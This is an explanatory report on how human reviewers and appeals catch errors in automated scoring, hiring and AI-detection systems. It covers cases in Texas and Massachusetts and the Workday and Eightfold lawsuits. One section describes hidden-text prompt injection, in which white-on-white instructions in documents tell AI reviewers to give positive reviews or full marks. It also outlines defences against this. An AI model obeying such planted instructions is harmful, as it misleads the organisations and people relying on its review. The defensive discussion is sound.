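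Reviewers who never see the machine's score can't anchor on it, and Texas hides the score from the people who mark its state tests. Independent judgements are also more useful to combine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different errors. But if the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, hiding its result and using only the reviewer's answer would reduce accuracy. With the hotel reviews, accuracy would have fallen from 73% to 55%. It is safer to compare the two answers afterwards and send disagreements to a second reviewer.

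Requiring a written reason only for overrides, as many managers naturally would, makes disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing, and the annotation experiment suggests that people will then correct fewer errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. A reason should mention a fact from the case, such as "no bus licence", because a reviewer can write "score too low" without opening the file. A reason drafted by software doesn't show that the reviewer examined the case.

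The evidence that a machine's explanations help reviewers is weaker. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, though the 2026 analysis linked them to larger gains over people working alone. A link to the relevant page is better than a paragraph of reasoning because the reviewer can check it quickly.

Giving each reviewer fewer cases is expensive but hard to avoid. An examiner who approves 400 marks in a four-hour afternoon has 36 seconds for each. More time does not guarantee a better review, though. Wilson and colleagues gave participants about a minute for each qualified CV, to match real recruitment, and the participants still followed the AI. An organisation should first measure how long it takes to read the original material and reach a decision, then set the workload accordingly. If it cannot afford that for every case, it should review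 fewer cases properly and disclose that the others are automated.

Training has had limited results. In the hiring experiment, some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, like those used in many workplace courses. They chose candidates who did not fit the stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The behavior of the most confident Greek teachers suggests that general knowledge of AI is not enough either. Practice at finding planted errors, with immediate feedback, is more promising because it shows reviewers which mistakes they miss.

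Reviewers also need protected authority to disagree. An employer can promise not to penalise a recruiter for a reasonable override that turns out badly, and can examine careless agreement as critically as careless disagreement. Unlike the other remedies, this addresses the fear of blame. But authority without feedback can lower accuracy, as it did for the probation officers whose overrides made predictions worse. The employer should therefore track whether each reviewer's overrides are right, and narrow the authority of those whose overrides usually make results worse.

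An organisation can test any of these changes by randomly assigning half of its reviewers to the new procedure and planting the same errors for both halves. If reviewers using the old procedure catch 30 of 100 errors and those using the new one catch 50, the difference is probably not due to chance. A rise from 30 to 35 could easily be chance, and would not yet justify doubling the time each review takes.

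## When automated review decides: errors, manipulation, lost skills and appeals

A reviewer might catch only half of a machine's errors, but without review, all of them take effect. The harm depends on how many people each error affects and whether anyone can find and correct it.

### One rule, thousands of cases

A faulty rule in a marking system affects every script, not just those marked by one examiner. Texas had a mild case of this in 2026. Some questions in its state reading tests ask students to type a single word, number or phrase. If the correct answer is "first", the original scoring rules may give no credit for "ferst", although an expert might decide that the student deserves it. Menchaca (2026) reports in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that about 27,200 students gained credit when experts reviewed such answers in a yearly check. That was 1.7% of the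 exams they reviewed. The automated engine that scores longer answers and essays was not involved in these errors.

An error that is repeated affects more people, but it is also easier to correct. Once the experts had decided about "ferst", they could apply the decision to everyone who wrote it, and no student had to appeal. If hundreds of examiners had each decided separately, somebody would have had to reread all the answers to find out who had lost a mark.

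*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* describes a more serious failure in Massachusetts in 2025. The state uses AI to score essays in its school tests, and a technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. In mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not fit their essays. An assistant superintendent reread three of the essays. Two scores were off by one or two points, but the third essay had received 0 out of 7 and deserved a 6. The district told the state, and the testing contractor rescored the affected essays across 145 districts.

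The fault was hard to find because it affected only 0.2% of essays, far fewer than the share on which two competent examiners would disagree. People in Massachusetts rescore 10% of essays as a check. If they chose these at random, their sample should have contained about 140 of the faulty scores. But if people and software usually disagree on 13% of answers, as they did on short answers in Texas, the sample would also have contained almost 10,000 ordinary disagreements, and the faulty scores would barely have changed the overall agreement rate. A search for very large gaps, such as a 0 from the software and a 6 from a person, would have been much more likely to find the fault.

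The teacher found the fault because the state releases preliminary results to schools and gives them time to report problems. The teacher also knew the students and could see their essays. A rejected job applicant has nobody who knows them, can see both their application and the preliminary result, and has time to report a problem.

### The same rejection from every employer

An error can also repeat across organisations if they all use the same system. Suppose 1,000 suitable people each apply to three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. The table shows how many people each number of wrong rejections would affect:

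| Wrong rejections per person | Employers err independently | Employers share one system and its settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 800 |
| One | 384 | 0 |
| Two | 96 | 0 |
| Three | 8 | 200 |

Both columns show 600 wrong rejections, and each employer has the same error rate. But when the employers err independently, only 8 people are wrongly rejected by all three, compared with 200 when the employers share a system. Halving the shared system's errors would still leave 100 people without an offer from any of them.

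Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems erred independently. In the example, this is 20% divided by 0.8%, or 25. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than chance would explain. Results were mixed for systems built on the same general model, and depended on how developers had adapted it. Two employers that use different products based on one language model may therefore share fewer errors than their shared model would suggest.

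Employers can also lose from sharing a system. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that hire from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate human evaluator. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second takes the next candidate on the same list, so nobody reassesses a good candidate whom the algorithm ranked too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the firms can end up with worse employees on average than if both had used people, even though each firm has good reason to adopt the algorithm.

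Real employers fall between the two columns of the table, because they set different criteria and because human recruiters also share prejudices. An employer cannot tell from its own records which column it is closer to, since its error rate is 20% in both. Only someone who can compare outcomes across employers, such as a regulator or the vendor, can count the people whom all of them reject.

### What the Texas rescoring figures mean

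Schools in Texas can ask for a person to rescore a student's written answers. Requests about reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores. Software had originally given 58% of those scores and people the other 42%.

These figures do not mean that the software was wrong 58% of the time, or even that it was less accurate than people. An error rate is the number of wrong scores divided by all the scores of the same kind, whereas the 58% only divides the raised scores according to who gave them first. Suppose that software had given 75% of the scores that schools challenged, which is roughly its share of all scores:

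| First scorer | Scores challenged | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 48,367 | 7,714 | 16% |
| People | 16,122 | 5,586 | 35% |

People would then look twice as unreliable as the software. That conclusion would be unfair too, because Texas sends people many of the hardest answers to score. If software had instead given 58% of the challenged scores, people and software would look equally reliable.

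About 21% of requests succeeded overall, but this is not an error rate, because schools challenge the scores that look wrong to them. Requests tripled from 2025 to 2026 while corrections only doubled, so the success rate must have fallen from roughly 31%. That would happen if schools challenged their most suspicious scores first and less obvious ones later. A raised score also shows only that a human scorer disagreed with the original score, and human scorers disagree with one another too.

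The state's random sample is a much better guide to the engine's accuracy than the requests are, but the requests show that thousands of children had a score that a second reader thought too low. The Texas Education Agency responds that having people score every essay would take four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. That may be a good reason to keep the engine, but it is also a reason to spend some of the savings on finding its mistakes.

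### Accusing students because of an AI detector

Schools and universities also use *AI detectors* to judge whether a student or a machine wrote an essay. These programs look for statistical patterns typical of language models and give the essay a score. A false positive can do more harm than a wrong mark, because an honest student may be accused of cheating.

ABC News reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the figures overstated, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. Some students waited months for a result, and investigators asked some for their notes and browsing history to prove they had done their own work. The university stopped using its AI detector in March 2025.

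Detectors of AI writing vary widely in accuracy. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven of them on 91 TOEFL essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classified about 61% of these essays as AI-written, though they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Newer commercial tools are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several detectors. The best one made almost no errors on longer passages, while an older open-source detector wrongly flagged at least 30% of human writing. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, says its false positive rate is under 1% for whole documents.

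Even 1% can produce many false accusations if few students cheat. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written ones:

| Essays written by AI | False positive rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged essays that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 10% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
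| 2% | 0.1% | 180 | 10 | 5% |

With a 1% false positive rate, a flag is wrong about one time in eleven if 10% of essays are AI-written, but more than one time in three if only 2% are. A disciplinary panel that hears "the detector is 99% accurate" may not realise this. The panel also can't treat a second flag on the same student's work as independent evidence, because a style that triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again.

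Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advises exam boards to treat AI detectors as evidence and not as "sole determinants", and to consider both false positives and missed cases. This is good advice, but detector scores are hard to contest. Plagiarism software shows the source a student copied, so anyone can compare the two texts, whereas a detector gives only a number, which leaves an honest student with nothing specific to rebut. The investigator should look for evidence independent of the score, such as earlier drafts, references that do not exist, or a conversation in which the student explains the argument. Without such evidence, the score should not lead to a penalty.

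### Mobley v. Workday

Two American lawsuits may determine what rejected job applicants can demand from the companies that build hiring software. In one, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He and three other named applicants accuse Workday of discriminating by race, age, disability and sex.

A hundred rejections do not show that one system caused them. If someone has a 2% chance of getting each job and the outcomes are independent, the chance of 100 rejections in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. At a 5% chance per job, it falls to 0.6%. The applicants therefore need evidence about how the software treated people like them. So far, the court has ruled mostly on whether they may seek that evidence.

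| Date | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The applicants may sue Workday as an agent of the employers, but not as an employment agency |
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over may join a preliminary nationwide group for the age claim |
| May and July 2026 | Workday need not hand over its customers' applicant data |
| June 2026 | Most of the newer claims may proceed, including claims under California law by people outside the state |

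Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the agent theory survived because it was plausible that employers had delegated to Workday the traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, Strydom (2026) describes the court's limit on this theory, under which a spreadsheet's maker is not the agent of an employer that uses it to filter out everyone over 40. Likewise, the age group covers applicants processed by Workday's own AI features, but not those an employer screened only by criteria it chose itself.

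In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also allowed a claim that the software penalises disabled applicants through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it. Workday denies all the allegations and says its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

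More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. According to the law firm DWT (2025), the court's approval was the first of two steps, and the court looks more closely after the parties have exchanged evidence. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group and refuse the applicants' request for broader class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of those who joined. It also says the applicants report the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

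That last argument is a fair reply to anyone who treats rejection as proof. But most applications fail whatever software an employer uses, so individual reports cannot show that the features made no difference. A better test would compare the rejection rates of similar older and younger applicants with the features on and off. This evidence is hard to get because employers own the applicant data and, according to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include age. The argument that recruiters made the decisions also depends on whether they considered the applications or simply followed the scores, which may vary by employer.

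Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. As of December 2026, no court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler and another applicant sued Eightfold AI in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they allege that the company collects information about applicants from social media and other online sources, scores the applicants from 0 to 5, and sells the results to employers. They argue that such a score is a consumer report, like a credit report, under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, a claim that does not require them to prove discrimination. If they are right, applicants would have a right to know about the score and to dispute mistakes.

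The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, according to Mondaq. If a court found a million such violations, Eightfold could owe between $100 million and $1 billion. Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates share intentionally or its customers provide. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act does not cover software that analyses information for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

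The case has moved from a California state court to federal court and was still at the pleading stage in late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In October, Mills still treated the main question as open in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026).

If the plaintiffs win, Eightfold would have to let applicants dispute or correct the data behind their scores, according to Built In. This would help an applicant whose profile lists the wrong employer, but it would do less for one whose data is accurate and whose score rests on a poor prediction. That applicant would need a claim more like Mobley's and would have to prove much more.

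### Hidden text and writing for the scorer

The errors described so far are accidental, but people also have reasons to cause them. An applicant, a student or a supplier may hide text in a document so that software reads it but a person does not see it, for example by using white letters on a white page. The hidden text might be an instruction to recommend the applicant, award full marks or report that every clause is standard. Language models sometimes follow such instructions because they receive the document and the reviewer's instructions as one stream of text.

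In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 draft scientific papers, some of which told AI reviewers to write only positive reviews. A person reading the printed page would not have noticed them. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules.

An organisation can compare the text that its software extracted with an image of the page, and send any document where the two differ to a person. It can also limit what a hidden instruction could do if it reached the model. In PolicyGuard, for example, a hidden instruction could make the language model answer one narrow question wrongly, but it could not directly make the system approve the contract, because a fixed rule decides whether a clause complies. None of these defences is complete, so the organisation should plant harmless hidden instructions in test documents and check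 which ones get past them.

People often manipulate automated review without using hidden text. Applicants copy phrases from the job advertisement, and students learn which features earn marks. When ETS invited experts to fool an early version of its essay-scoring software in 2001, one wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them 37 times and got a very high score. In the CV experiments by Xu and colleagues, applicants gained an advantage if the language model screening their CV had also written its summary.

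Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants mention "route planning" in their CVs, and 240 of those 300 can do it. The phrase is a useful signal because 80% of the applicants who use it have the skill. If all 1,000 learn that the software looks for the phrase and add it, it no longer distinguishes between them. Tests on past applications will still show that it works, so the employer must keep testing on new ones. Until everyone adds the phrase, applicants who cannot afford coaching, or are too honest to add it, will lose out.

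Employers sometimes refuse to explain their scores because they fear helping applicants cheat. This fear is reasonable when the score depends on a phrase that applicants can simply add to an application. It is much less reasonable when the score depends on something the job requires, since a driver who gets a bus licence after learning that it matters has become a better candidate. A criterion that becomes useless once applicants know about it was probably a poor measure already.

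### Whether reviewers lose their skills

An organisation needs skilled people to find these errors, hear appeals and take over when the software fails. If they rarely judge cases without the software, they may get worse at it.

In medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. A few months later, when they worked without the AI, they found one in 22.4%. They may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the number of examinations rose over the same period, so fatigue or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

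Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they had practised little. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as tracking their position and recognising a failed instrument. Reviewing contracts or essays consists almost entirely of that kind of thinking.

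People who are still learning risk never acquiring the skill. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, access to GPT-4 raised scores on math practice problems by 48%. When the researchers took it away for an exam, the students scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Junior lawyers have traditionally learned by reading routine contracts, which are the first that companies hand over to software.

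There is little direct evidence about skill loss among examiners, recruiters or contract lawyers, and some lost skills don't matter, since few accountants need to add long columns of figures by hand. But an exam board that lets AI mark everything for ten years may have nobody left who can tell whether the marks are right. The simplest precaution is to have people judge a regular share of cases without seeing the software's result. An organisation needs such a sample anyway to measure the software's error rate, so this adds little work. The sample should include some difficult cases, because reviewers who see only easy ones will get worse at judging hard ones.

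### What a working appeal needs

Someone who receives a wrong result needs five things to get it corrected.

People must know that a decision was automated and that they can challenge it. Claims Journal reports that experts say there are few lawsuits over AI hiring partly because applicants don't know when employers use AI.

A student who learns only that an essay scored 11 cannot tell whether the system overlooked a paragraph. In Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), Ian Bauckham is reported as telling MPs that students should be able to ask why they received a mark. He also warned that appeals in England, in which a second person reviews the marking, would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the main marker.

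**Records.** The organisation should keep the original document, the text that the software extracted, the software's version and settings, its output, and a record of what the human reviewer saw and did. Running the software again later may give a different result, because the provider may have updated the model. Strydom also advises employers to record which AI features they turned on and why, because employers cannot rely on getting evidence from the vendor. In Workday's case, for example, the court let the company keep its own bias tests of one tool confidential as legal advice.

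The same model will often repeat its mistake, and a person who sees the first result may anchor on it, so someone new should judge the case before seeing that result.

The person reviewing an appeal must be able to change the result in time for the change to matter. An employer that has already filled the post can do little for a candidate whose appeal succeeds, so it should hear appeals before it makes an offer or keep a few interview places open for successful appellants.

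The effects of these conditions multiply. Suppose an employer wrongly rejects 1,000 people. If half of them learn that software made the decision, a fifth of those appeal, and the reviewer corrects 70% of the mistakes appealed, only 70 people get a correction. A perfect reviewer would raise that to 100, but telling everyone that software made the decision would raise it to 140 if the same share appealed. An employer that spends money only on training its reviewers may therefore correct fewer mistakes than it would by informing more people.

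When an appeal succeeds, the organisation should also check for the same error elsewhere. Massachusetts did this well. After a teacher in Lowell complained about a few essays, the state corrected about 1,400 scores, including those of students in other districts.

### Who appeals, and which errors stay hidden

Requests for rescoring in Texas rose more than twentyfold in two years. Worse scoring is very unlikely to explain the whole increase. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes it to media coverage and to superintendents telling one another about the process. A child's chance of a correction therefore depended partly on whether the right person in the district had heard about rescoring. This supports Huq's worry that appeals favour people with more knowledge and money.

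Fees can also discourage appeals. Exam boards in England charge for a review of marking and generally refund the fee if the grade changes. Suppose a school pays $50 for each request and gets it back if the score rises. At the 2026 success rate in Texas, it would lose about $190 in fees for each score that rose. A wealthy school can treat this as a routine expense, but a poor one may challenge only the most obvious errors, or none. Abolishing the fee would bring in more weak appeals, which cost money to review and can add new errors. A better compromise is to waive the fee for students from poor families and let schools submit a few cases free.

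Even free appeals would reveal only the errors that hurt the people who can appeal. A student who gets five marks too many has no reason to complain, and neither does a supplier whose bad clause the buyer's software missed. Suppose a system marks 500 students too high and 500 too low, so its errors balance. If 100 of the students marked too low appeal successfully, 400 marks remain too low and 500 too high. The results as a whole are now slightly too generous, but anyone who studies only the appeals will conclude that the system is harsh.

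The Texas Tribune reports that Texas did not lower anyone's score when it corrected scores on the short typed answers. This was humane, since the students had done nothing wrong and may have made plans based on their results. But where places are limited, one student's undeservedly high mark can deprive another of a place. An organisation can leave published results alone and still look for errors in people's favour by including high marks, accepted applicants and approved contracts in its random checks. It can then correct the system before the next exam or hiring round.
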